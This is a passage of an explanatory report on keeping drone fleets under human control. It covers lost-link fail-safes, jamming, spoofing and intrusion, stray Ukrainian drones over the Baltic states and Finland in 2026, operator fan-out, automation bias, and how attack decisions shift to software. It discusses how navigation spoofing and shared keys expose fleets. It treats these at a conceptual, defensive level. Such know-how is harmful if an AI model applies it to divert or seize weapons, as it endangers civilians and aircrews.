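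A reasonable compromise is to change the fallback during the flight. The drone might return if it loses its link over friendly territory but continue if it loses it close to its assigned target, with a timer that disarms the weapon after, say, 20 minutes without contact. But every switch between fallbacks creates another chance for two instructions to conflict, as they apparently did in the Fire Scout.

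If all this fails, a government can still try to shoot down its own drone. According to The Register, a US fighter shot down an MQ-9 Reaper that had not followed its safety procedure over Afghanistan, before the drone could cross into a neighbouring country. That took one crewed aircraft for a single drone, which no air force could keep up if it lost control of its whole fleet.

### From one runaway to a thousand

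Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet flies 10,000 sorties a day, 2% of them lose their link, and the fail-safe fails in 1% of those cases. On average, 200 drones would lose their link each day and two would become uncontrolled, or about 730 a year. If the faults are unrelated, ten or more drones would become uncontrolled on the same day only about once in 60 years.

Now suppose a network outage cuts off 1,000 drones at the same moment. The fail-safe is as reliable as before, but ten drones are uncontrolled at once. A police force or air defence unit that could handle two in a day may be unable to handle ten in a minute. If every drone's lost-link software has the same fault, and the outage triggers it, all 1,000 are uncontrolled.

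A 1% failure rate can mean that one drone in a hundred fails in every outage, or that every drone works in 99 outages and all of them fail in the hundredth, for instance because the outage coincided with a change of date that the software handles wrongly. In a fleet of 1,000, both patterns average ten uncontrolled drones per outage. It would be hard to tell them apart by testing single aircraft, and a fleet with the second problem would have a perfect record until every drone failed at once. Operators can reduce the risk of such a shared failure by installing updates on part of the fleet first, or by keeping two different versions of the lost-link software in service.

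Even a working fail-safe can cause trouble when many drones use it at once. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft page from the manual of the delivery firm DroneUp, lists server failure among the causes of a lost link, after which the aircraft returns home. One failed server could therefore send many aircraft to the same few landing sites at once. Unless the software gives them different heights and arrival times, they risk colliding.

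### How often links and fail-safes fail

Real rates are hard to find, and no detailed figures more recent than Skyward's have turned up. O'Neill and Dulal counted automatic returns on 13 of the 244 flights that had data, or 5.3%. Crews deliberately flew some routes through areas where the signal had already failed, which raises the figure. But it leaves out about a dozen returns that pilots reported on flights without usable logs.

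An older NASA study by Jung, Drew and colleagues, *Initial Approach to Collect Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-nominal Operational Situations Data*, found a similar rate. In trials from 2017, 4 of 47 flights (8.5%) lost the link, which the researchers defined as more than ten seconds without a usable signal. These drones were within about 1.3 km of their ground stations, with a clear line of sight. Another 71 flights had no data showing whether the link was lost, and Jung and colleagues suspect that some operators were not monitoring it at all.

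There is even less evidence on whether the fallbacks work. On 31 December 2021 one of Skyward's drones lost its link directly above its pilot and flew away. The alarm on the screen meant that the drone would abandon its route and land, but 13 minutes later the control station showed it still moving, at 47 feet below the ground. The crew found it in a wood a quarter to half a mile away. O'Neill and Dulal do not give a cause for the flyaway. One flyaway in about 13 lost links suggests a failure rate of about 8%, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 30%.

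For a search-and-rescue swarm over thinly populated land, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets targets of fewer than one lost link per 100,000 flight hours and fewer than one uncontrolled crash of a single drone per ten million. The crash target is strict even though few people live below, because a drone out of control could leave its geofence and endanger other aircraft or the rest of the swarm. Skyward's 13 returns in 165 flight hours are nearly 8,000 times the rate that the lost-link target allows, although one mobile connection is a much weaker link than a well-equipped swarm would have.

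Flight experience alone could not confirm that a fleet meets the crash target. The fleet would need to fly about 30 million hours without an uncontrolled crash to show this with 95% confidence. At 10,000 half-hour sorties a day, that would take more than 16 years, during which the software would change many times. Designers instead have to analyse the parts and show that their faults are independent, but this analysis can miss a fault that the parts share.

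European rules now require operators to report the loss of a command link when it endangers an aircraft or a person, or could have done so, according to Unmanned Airspace. Participants in two FAA programmes also report lesser anomalies, but the FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021) calls for a report only when something has gone wrong. These reports could add to what is known about lost links, but regulators cannot calculate a rate from them without a count of the uneventful flights.

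## Can an adversary divert or take over a drone fleet?

Press reports often use "taking control" of a drone to mean any of four kinds of enemy interference: blocking its signal, deceiving its navigation, entering its command system, or capturing it intact. Each calls for different defences, and only an adversary inside the command system can give the fleet orders as its owner would.

### Denial, deception, intrusion and capture

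Jamming blocks the signals a drone receives, usually from its command link or from navigation satellites. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away and their signals arrive very faint. Jamming does not let an adversary choose where the drone goes next, which depends on the drone's other instruments.

An inertial navigation system uses motion sensors to work out how far the drone has moved since its last known position. It needs no radio signal, so nobody can jam it, but its small errors add up while it runs alone. Visual navigation can correct these errors by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. It works badly in fog or over snow, and hardly at all over open sea, which has no landmarks.

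Spoofing sends a drone false navigation signals instead of blocking the real ones. A navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, so false signals with the wrong timing produce a wrong position. If they place the drone 10 km east of its true position, the autopilot will fly 10 km west to correct the supposed error. The government may still be able to send orders, but it no longer knows where the drone is if it relies on the drone's own position estimate.

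Armed forces use encrypted navigation signals, which an adversary cannot imitate without the secret code. Encryption does not stop jamming, so a drone that rejects false signals may still be left without a usable one. Software can also detect false signals by comparing the satellite position with the drone's motion sensors. If the satellite position jumps by 10 km in a second while the motion sensors register nothing unusual, the software should stop relying on the satellite signal. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to detect because it resembles the ordinary error of the motion sensors.

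Intrusion means entering the command system and sending orders that the drone accepts as genuine. The main defence is to authenticate orders. The control station attaches a code to each order, calculated from the order's content and a secret key, and the drone rejects any order whose code does not match. If the calculation includes a number that increases with each order, the drone can also reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

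An intruder may attack the control station or the software updates. A drone that accepts only updates with its manufacturer's digital signature is protected against outsiders, who cannot forge the signature. It is not protected against a manufacturer that misuses its signing key or a thief who steals the key.

Capturing a drone may take no electronic skill, since drones can run out of fuel or crash-land on their own. The captor gains one vehicle and perhaps its cryptographic keys and software. The owner can cancel the lost drone's key if each drone has its own, but if they all share one, the captor could gain access to the whole fleet's command system. Designers can reduce this risk by making a drone erase its keys when it detects tampering or has been out of contact for too long.

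### How a drone crosses a border with nobody steering it

A drone can reach the wrong country without any of its controls passing to an enemy. Suppose jamming removes satellite navigation and the drone continues on a heading that is wrong by 2 degrees. After 500 km, its sideways error is:

**500 km × tan 2° ≈ 17 km**

A drone that flies 2 degrees off course for 1,000 km ends up 35 km from its target. Some of Ukraine's targets on Russia's Baltic coast were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One of them, the port of Ust-Luga, is about 20 miles (32 km) from the Estonian border, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). An error of that size to the west would therefore be enough to put a drone over Estonia.

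Wind has a similar effect. A steady crosswind of 5 m/s pushes a drone that cannot measure its drift 18 km sideways every hour.

### The Baltic and Finnish incidents of 2026

In August 2025 a farmer in southern Estonia found the wreckage of a Ukrainian drone, apparently the first to enter the country. Such incidents became regular in 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the Baltic ports through which Russia exports oil.

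On 23 March a drone that Lithuanian radar had not detected crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania's Varėna district. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) think Russian electronic warfare probably pushed it off course during an attack on the port of Primorsk. The crash site is about 700 km from Primorsk, and the drone had flown over Belarus, so either its planned route ran unusually far west or it strayed much further than a 2-degree error would allow.

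Two days later, at about 2:30 am, another drone exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region, roughly ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 am a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. It injured nobody and did not affect the plant's output. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, said it carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. Air defences intercepted none of the three. Merilo told Military Times and other reporters that his forces could not fire at drones if doing so carried even a slight risk of affecting Russian territory.

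Two drones crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March. The one north of Kouvola had an unexploded warhead, which police destroyed in a controlled detonation, according to DW. Searchers found a third drone on a frozen lake in Parikkala at the end of March and a fourth in Iitti in April. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), a Finnish report on the later investigation, adds that each carried a few kilograms of explosives. One had blown up when it hit trees, and the authorities detonated the other three. DW identifies the Kouvola drone as an AN196, but the head of the police investigation said that all four were Vendettas, which measure about two metres by two.

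On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia. Four empty oil tanks were damaged at a depot in Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border (Reuters, 2026). Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for uncrewed systems, later said that both drones had hit the same point. He suggests in European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) that their software was looking for targets and mistook the tanks for similar ones in Russia. If so, jamming brought the drones to the wrong country, and their own software then chose a target there.

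Another possible explanation for the shared impact point is that the two drones had the same programmed destination and were misled by the same false signal, though it would be quite a coincidence for them to come down on an oil depot. The affair brought down the Latvian government. The defence minister lost his post over the handling of the stray drones, and the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, announced her resignation on 14 May.

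Five days later, NATO shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. The drone had entered from Russia at about noon, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). Romanian F-16s based in Lithuania were training nearby. Their pilots identified the drone by sight and shot it down with one missile at 12:14 pm, south of the town of Põltsamaa. The next day, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius into underground car parks, the first time this had happened in the capital of a NATO and EU country, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*.

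French jets shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, the first interception there, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia in 1st such interception*. NATO jets destroyed another over eastern Latvia on 14 August. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night of 10–11 November, and that one of the alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

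These drones were a small share of those Ukraine launched. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an analysis from Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reports that Ukraine launched hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few strayed. Estonia later reported that 39 drones had entered its airspace by 2 December, on 12 separate days, and that six had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The defence minister, Martin Herem, compared this with the thousands that Ukraine had used on Russian targets near Estonia.

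Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the share would be about 2%. The true number of entries may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. The count also leaves out drones that entered only other countries and drones that crashed in Russia or the sea because of jamming, so it doesn't measure how often jamming works.

### Did Russia send them there on purpose?

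Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in March that Ukraine had intelligence showing that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones in every case, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). He said the motive was propaganda. Lithuania's foreign minister has also called the redirection deliberate. The motive is plausible, since the crashes have strained Ukraine's relations with some of its closest allies, and Russia has used them to claim that the Baltic states are helping Ukraine to attack.

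Others see the diversions as a side effect of Russia's efforts to protect its own sites. When the first drone came down in Estonia in 2025, Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonian military intelligence, said that Russia jams signals to shield strategic infrastructure and was not aiming at Estonia (TVP World, 2025). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers claims that Russia systematically takes over drones and sends them into NATO territory "likely exaggerated". Herem also raises the possibility that somebody set the route wrongly, without any Russian action.

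Part of the dispute comes from loose wording. After one of the shoot-downs, the Latvian defence ministry said the drone had entered the country as a result of Russian electronic warfare. Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia's electronic warfare sent it there* (2026) treats this as support for Ukraine's version, but Russian electronic warfare is the cause in both versions. Similarly, Gayle and Schultz (2026), in *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace*, write that Ukraine blamed Russia for taking control of the drones, but a drone that follows a stored route may have no command link to take over. The two sides actually disagree about whether Russia wanted the drones away from its ports or over NATO territory in particular.

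Four kinds of evidence could help to decide this.

| Evidence | If the drones strayed as a side effect | If Russia redirected them on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation logs from the wreckage | No position, or the same false position that other receivers nearby were getting | A false position that kept changing so as to lead that drone over the border |
| Recordings of the interference | Strongest around ports and bases | Active along the border even where there is no Russian site to protect |
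| Tracks of every drone that strayed | Scattered, with many ending in Russia or at sea | Bunched towards NATO territory |
| Intercepted Russian orders | Instructions to protect a site | Instructions to send drones to a particular country |

Little information about this is public. In the most careful inquiry so far, Finland's police and border guard concluded in September that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown all four drones off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). This favours the explanation that the diversion was a side effect of jamming, because jamming alone cannot direct a drone to a chosen destination. But the investigators could reconstruct the routes only over the gulf, and their finding does not show what the Russian operators intended.

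The drone tracks seen from Estonia are ambiguous. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that on one night, some of the drones near the country flew in straight lines and others did not. A crooked track suggests interference, but either explanation can account for it. On 1 September, a drone heading for the Estonian city of Narva turned back towards Russia before reaching the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). That would be odd if Russia were steering it into Estonia, though it is only one drone.

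It is also hard to tell whether a victim of jamming was the intended target, because jamming covers a wide area. The War Zone reports that when an aircraft carrying the British defence secretary lost its GPS signal near Kaliningrad in 2024, an analyst counted 511 other aircraft with the same problem in the region that day.

On this evidence, a side effect is the better explanation for most of the incidents. Only a small share of the drones strayed, and if Russia could steer them at will, it would probably have sent more across, unless it was holding back to keep the practice deniable. An intermediate possibility is that Russian operators use false positions to push drones away from Ust-Luga, knowing that some will then cross into Estonia and content with that result. Ukraine might settle the matter by publishing its intelligence.

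### What did Ukraine owe its neighbours?

A state may not send its military aircraft through another country's airspace without permission, whatever its intentions. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) allow a plea of force majeure when an event beyond a state's control makes compliance impossible, but not if the state has accepted the risk. Ukraine could make this plea more convincingly for the first crash in 2025 than for those of November 2026, by which time it had known for months that drones near these ports sometimes ended up across the border.

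Ukraine owed its neighbours at least careful routes, quick warnings, help with investigations and payment for damage, even though Russia's invasion and jamming had created the danger. Ukraine apologised to Finland, Latvia and Estonia and offered to send experts. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was in daily contact with the Baltic governments (*How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). The Finnish prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability and closed the case.

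Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said that Ukraine should keep its flight paths "as far from the NATO territory as possible", as quoted in AP's *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone*. His Polish counterpart told Ukraine to be more precise. Routes farther from NATO territory would be a military disadvantage if they forced the drones to fly for longer over Russian air defences.

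A geofence along the border would not stop a spoofed drone, but a timer could disarm the warhead after a set period without a reliable position fix. Ukraine has an obvious reason to refuse such a timer, because Russian jamming would also disarm drones still on their way to Russian targets.

Neighbouring countries have to stop the drones. Herem said that keeping Estonia's existing anti-drone weapons ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year, which he did not think reasonable in peacetime.

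### From one drone to a whole fleet

Iran's capture of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone, is often cited as proof that an enemy can hijack a drone. Iran displayed the largely intact aircraft in December 2011 and claimed that its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of it and brought it down. An Iranian engineer described a mixture of jamming and spoofing, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published evidence that settles whether Iran took control of the drone.

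In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone in a test for the US government. False GPS signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot descended until a safety pilot took over. The test showed that spoofing can move a real aircraft, but the helicopter relied on unencrypted civilian signals, so the result does little to support Iran's account of what happened to a military drone.

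No adversary is publicly confirmed to have entered the command system of a whole drone fleet and flown the fleet itself. In 2011 malware infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones, but the Air Force said its pilots could fly their aircraft securely throughout. A government that lost a fleet this way would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public cases is only moderately reassuring.

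Diverting many drones is much easier than commanding them. One transmitter can disturb every unprotected receiver within range, even if the adversary knows nothing about the fleet's keys or software. But the adversary cannot assign the drones new targets or call them back, and may not know where they will land.

An adversary needs a weakness that all the vehicles share, such as a common key, a central server or a single channel for updates, to command the fleet. Governments use these shared parts because they let a few people direct a thousand drones. Giving each drone its own key would force an intruder who attacks the radio links to break into the drones one at a time, but it would not protect the fleet from an intruder who breaks into the server that holds all the keys.

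## How many drones can one person supervise?

A government can lose control of a drone fleet because the people supervising it have too little time to attend to every drone, even if all the communication links work and no enemy has interfered. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of drones one operator can manage without neglecting any of them.

### Deriving fan-out

Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention, perhaps to receive a new route, and can then work alone for 120 seconds. The 20 seconds is its interaction time and the 120 seconds is its neglect time. While the first drone works alone, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, which makes seven in all:

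**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7**

An operator with seven drones has no spare seconds, and drones do not ask for help in an orderly sequence. When two need attention at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 10 seconds in a queue, the result is:

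**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 5**

With five drones, the operator is busy for 100 seconds in every 150, or 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so five is the more realistic figure. Even this version of the formula gives an upper limit, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against reading it as a forecast.

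Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the basic formula, which is based on the share of an operator's time that each robot takes. If each robot takes a seventh of the operator's time, the operator can run seven. Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, which an observer cannot see. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated the interaction effort. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the time a robot can be left alone to work out how much multitasking a design allows.

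The formula has several weaknesses. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time and so raises its fan-out, even though the job takes longer. More obstacles shorten the neglect time, so a figure measured over open farmland is a poor guide to a city. Interaction time also grows with the size of the fleet, because the operator has to remember what each drone was doing. The formula assumes the drones are alike and independent, but in a swarm, a problem with one drone can delay the others.

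*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator believes it can. A nervous operator checks too often and wastes attention. In the study, the two most common versions of the formula both overestimated fan-out, and the error grew as the operator's belief moved further from the robot's real ability.

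### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in queues, 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong. Sometimes a drone circled over its target because the operator had forgotten to order it to fire. Sometimes a drone flew into a danger zone and the operator did not turn it away.

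Including all this waiting cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest cut, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the drones spent far longer waiting for the operator to notice that they needed attention than waiting in a queue, and an operator can't shorten that delay by working faster.

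### Fifteen seconds for each decision

The same arithmetic applies when a person has to approve attacks. Suppose an operator supervises 40 drones, and each reports a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has 15 seconds for each decision, without a break. In that time, the operator has to study the picture, look for civilians nearby, apply the rules of engagement and answer.

If 40 drones send a total of four requests a minute and a proper check takes a minute, checking them all needs four people who never pause, or six who are busy about 70% of the time. If the requests come at random, they will also bunch up, with more than a quarter arriving within five seconds of the previous one.

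When the operator falls behind, drones that wait for approval will attack late or not at all, while drones that attack unless someone objects will carry out attacks that nobody has examined. With 40 drones and a 30-second veto window like the one in the experiment, an average of two countdowns would be running at any moment.

### Who receives the order?

A commander can avoid much of this work by directing the swarm as a unit, because ordering 40 drones to search a valley takes no longer than ordering four. Swarms differ in how orders reach the individual drones.

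| | Centralised | Hierarchical | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Every drone, from one control station | A leader drone in each group | Whichever drones are in range |
| How it spreads | The station contacts each drone separately | Leaders pass it to their groups | Each drone passes it to its neighbours |
| How a recall reaches everyone | The station calls each drone and waits for an acknowledgement | Through the leaders, who report back | From neighbour to neighbour, often with no list of who has received it |
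| When a drone is lost | Its task stays undone until the station reassigns it | The leader reassigns it, but a lost leader needs a successor | The neighbours take over |
| When the station is lost | All drones fall back on their lost-link procedures | Groups can continue under their leaders | The swarm can continue on its last orders |

Suppose a government recalls 100 drones while one link in 20 is down. In a centralised swarm, about five drones miss the recall, and the station can tell which ones because they do not acknowledge it. In a hierarchical swarm with ten groups of ten, the same failure rate on the links to the leaders gives a 40% chance that at least one whole group misses it. In a decentralised swarm, the recall can travel around a broken link. If the number of drones that have received it doubles every second, all 100 have it within seven seconds. But a group that has drifted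 out of radio range of the rest will carry on with its mission, and the commander may not know the group is missing.

Decentralised swarms probably cope best with losses, though the figures for this are weak. According to a preprint posted in August 2026, they stay effective after losing up to 30% of their drones, compared with 5% for centralised swarms. The preprint reviews other publications and does not test the two designs side by side. The 30% figure comes from computer simulations, including one with 50 robots in which 30% failed partway through. The 5% figure is based on a claim about pre-programmed fleets, such as those in light shows, whose drones do not reorganise when one fails. A centralised swarm might do much better if its station reassigned the lost drones' tasks.

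This resilience also makes a swarm harder to stop. A swarm that can carry on after losing 30% of its drones can also do so after 30% have obeyed a recall. The others may treat the departures as losses and take over the missing drones' targets. To prevent this, designers can make a recall override every other task, and number the orders so that an old attack order cannot replace a newer recall. They can also give attack orders an expiry time, which would eventually stop a group that never received the recall. However, an expiry time has the same drawback under jamming as a timer that disarms a warhead.

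### One commander, a hundred robots

The most ambitious published test of one person supervising a real swarm took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the final exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on two commanders who took turns sending small quadcopters and wheeled robots through a mock town.

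The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander could order a survey of a particular building, for example, and a central program called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles nearby. The robots planned their own routes and swapped places when their batteries ran low. The commander's workload was estimated every five seconds using data from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, reached that level.

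The busiest shift was on 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the plan was to launch all 91 available vehicles at once. The commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, and 70 of the shift's 127 overload readings occurred in that period. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 in all, so the hundred robots in the paper's title included simulated ones that day.

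Adams and colleagues answer their own question with "Yes!". Their results do show that one person can keep a very large group of robots busy, but three features of the trial limit what they say about control:

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. An ordinary soldier after a short course might struggle.
- Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots read them like barcodes. Nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a spade.
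- The team measured how hard the commanders worked, which does not reveal how well they judged. An operator who approves everything has an easy day. The headset also ruled out an eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload came from a model, although one commander rated it as the largest part.

The commander also had colleagues who watched for accidents, changed batteries and set up the dispatcher in another part of the command centre. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also about OFFSET, describes a team with five roles, including a swarm operator and an engineer who looks after the swarm's health. The team's commander plans the mission but "does not directly command the swarm". Counting one person per hundred robots therefore leaves out much of the staff.

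The number of drones one person can supervise matters to delivery firms as well as armed forces. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that large-scale drone delivery makes business sense but will require one person to be responsible for many drones.

### When the swarm changes size

Fleets grow and shrink during a mission, as drones crash or an operator takes over a colleague's group. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how these changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to say what colour it had been and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

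Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. People tended to rate a clip as more demanding after a small reduction than when the number had stayed the same, as if they were still tired from the larger swarm, and as less demanding after a small increase. When the number changed by eight, these differences in workload largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every reduction.

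An operator who suddenly takes over eight drones may be least reliable just after the handover, which is also when someone else's fleet is likely to be in trouble. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually. Their evidence is limited because spotting a missing dot is very different from running a mission, and they note that software could do most of this monitoring. Operators would then spend their time assigning tasks and handling new problems, which the studies did not test.

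### Accepting what the machine proposes

People under time pressure may begin to accept whatever the software suggests, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid, and missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were completely reliable.

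Cummings and Mitchell did not test for automation bias, but one of their results points to a related danger. In one version of their simulation, the computer highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, which was supposed to save operators' attention. Instead, operators became so absorbed in resolving future conflicts that they lost track of their drones, and fixing one conflict sometimes created another.

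Operators who approve targets are prone to automation bias because the software is nearly always right. The 40 drones in the earlier example produce 240 requests an hour. If the software is right 95% of the time, 12 of those requests are mistakes. An operator who approves all 240 will also be right 95% of the time and may get little feedback about the mistakes. Catching them requires independent information, but the operator often has only the picture that the software selected.

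A government could measure the problem by mixing known false targets into the requests during training and counting how many the operators reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. If operators reject very few of the false targets, requiring their approval adds little control.

### Control or command?

Meaningful human control is the contested standard that a person must understand, and be able to change, what a weapon does. Part of the dispute is over how much the person must be able to do. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026), a philosopher at Tilburg University, examines swarms in disaster response and argues that a human in the loop is not enough. People must be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Software has already filtered and ranked what operators see, and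 they may keep formal responsibility after losing any practical chance to interrupt. Blame then tends to fall on whoever was nearest the machine. An operator with 15 seconds per target could easily end up formally responsible for every approval without having had time to disagree.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written at the US National Defense University, defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient and want compulsory checkpoints where a person must decide before a situation escalates further. But they also allow people to exercise this ability "upstream", through the design of the system. This is a large concession, because at their highest level of autonomy people exercise almost all their judgement before the mission.

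*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the standard because "control" assumes fairly simple machines and an operator who micromanages them. It suggests that people direct autonomous systems in a similar spirit to mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army and that many Western armies favour. Under mission command, the commander explains the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

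Fan-out supports part of their case, because one person cannot carefully approve targets for 40 drones. Spending an hour choosing the area, the time limit and the permitted targets may protect civilians better than approving 240 targets in a hurry.

A commander who cannot intervene after launch has only planned the mission. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge can see that refugees are crossing it, ask for new instructions or refuse, and later face a court martial for the decision. A swarm can do only what its designers foresaw, and no court can punish it. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this difference, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. They also list monitoring the situation as a function of mission command, which a commander with no link to the swarm cannot do.

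Navies send submarines out of contact for long periods and still regard them as under command, which defenders of the idea could cite as a precedent. But a submarine has a captain on board who can recognise when the orders no longer make sense.

Command is the more realistic standard for a large swarm, as long as the commander can still change the orders or call off the mission. A government could check this in an exercise by sending an unannounced recall halfway through, then counting how many drones turn back and how long they take.

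## When does the decision to attack pass to software?

Armed forces can relieve an overloaded operator by letting software make part of the decision to attack. They have handed over the decision one function at a time. With each function, the operator's last decision comes earlier and covers more objects that the operator has never seen.

### From holding a target to searching an area

| What the software does | What a person still decides | When the last human decision comes |
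|---|---|---|
| Holds a target the pilot chose | Which object to hit, and whether to break off | Just before impact, if the link works |
| Finishes the attack after the link drops | Which object to hit | When the link drops, often seconds before impact |
| Selects among approved targets | Which objects, or kinds of object, the drone may hit | At approval, which may be hours earlier |
| Divides targets within a group | The targets and the order to start | At the order to start, or later if the group can receive an abort |
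| Searches an area for anything that fits a description | The area, the description and the time limit | At launch |

To track a target, the pilot marks it on the screen. The software stores how that part of the image looks, finds the best match in each new frame and steers the drone to keep the match in the centre. The pilot can watch the approach and break it off. But if the target is a lorry and it passes behind a tree, the best match in the next frame may be a different lorry.

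The same program can keep running when the link drops, so a drone needs hardly any new equipment to finish an attack alone. But the pilot can then no longer call the attack off. If a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 500 m from the target, it can't be recalled for the last 20 seconds, which is long enough for someone to walk up to the target. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, argues that the gap between weapons that finish an attack alone and fully autonomous ones is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. The gap is narrow in engineering terms, but it is still wide for the people on the ground, because a person has looked at the target and decided to attack it.

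"Approved targets" can be specific objects or any object of a certain type. If planners load pictures of five fuel tanks at known positions, and the software attacks whichever it recognises first, people have decided nearly everything. If planners approve any battle tank of a certain model, the software picks out vehicles that nobody has looked at. The drone is then an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

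Weapons in a group can divide targets by simple rules. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes how Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which is more than 20 years old, does this in a salvo. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which mark their places in a queue. If one drone misses, the next takes over its target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the queue, and those behind it may follow. A person might still have approved every target, but nobody would have decided that two drones should hit one target and none should hit another. Pasika, a Ukrainian system, leaves more decisions to people. Its drones find their own way to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike.

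In an area search, a commander might order attacks on any armoured vehicle in a certain valley over the next half hour. The vehicles the drones attack may not have been there when the commander decided.

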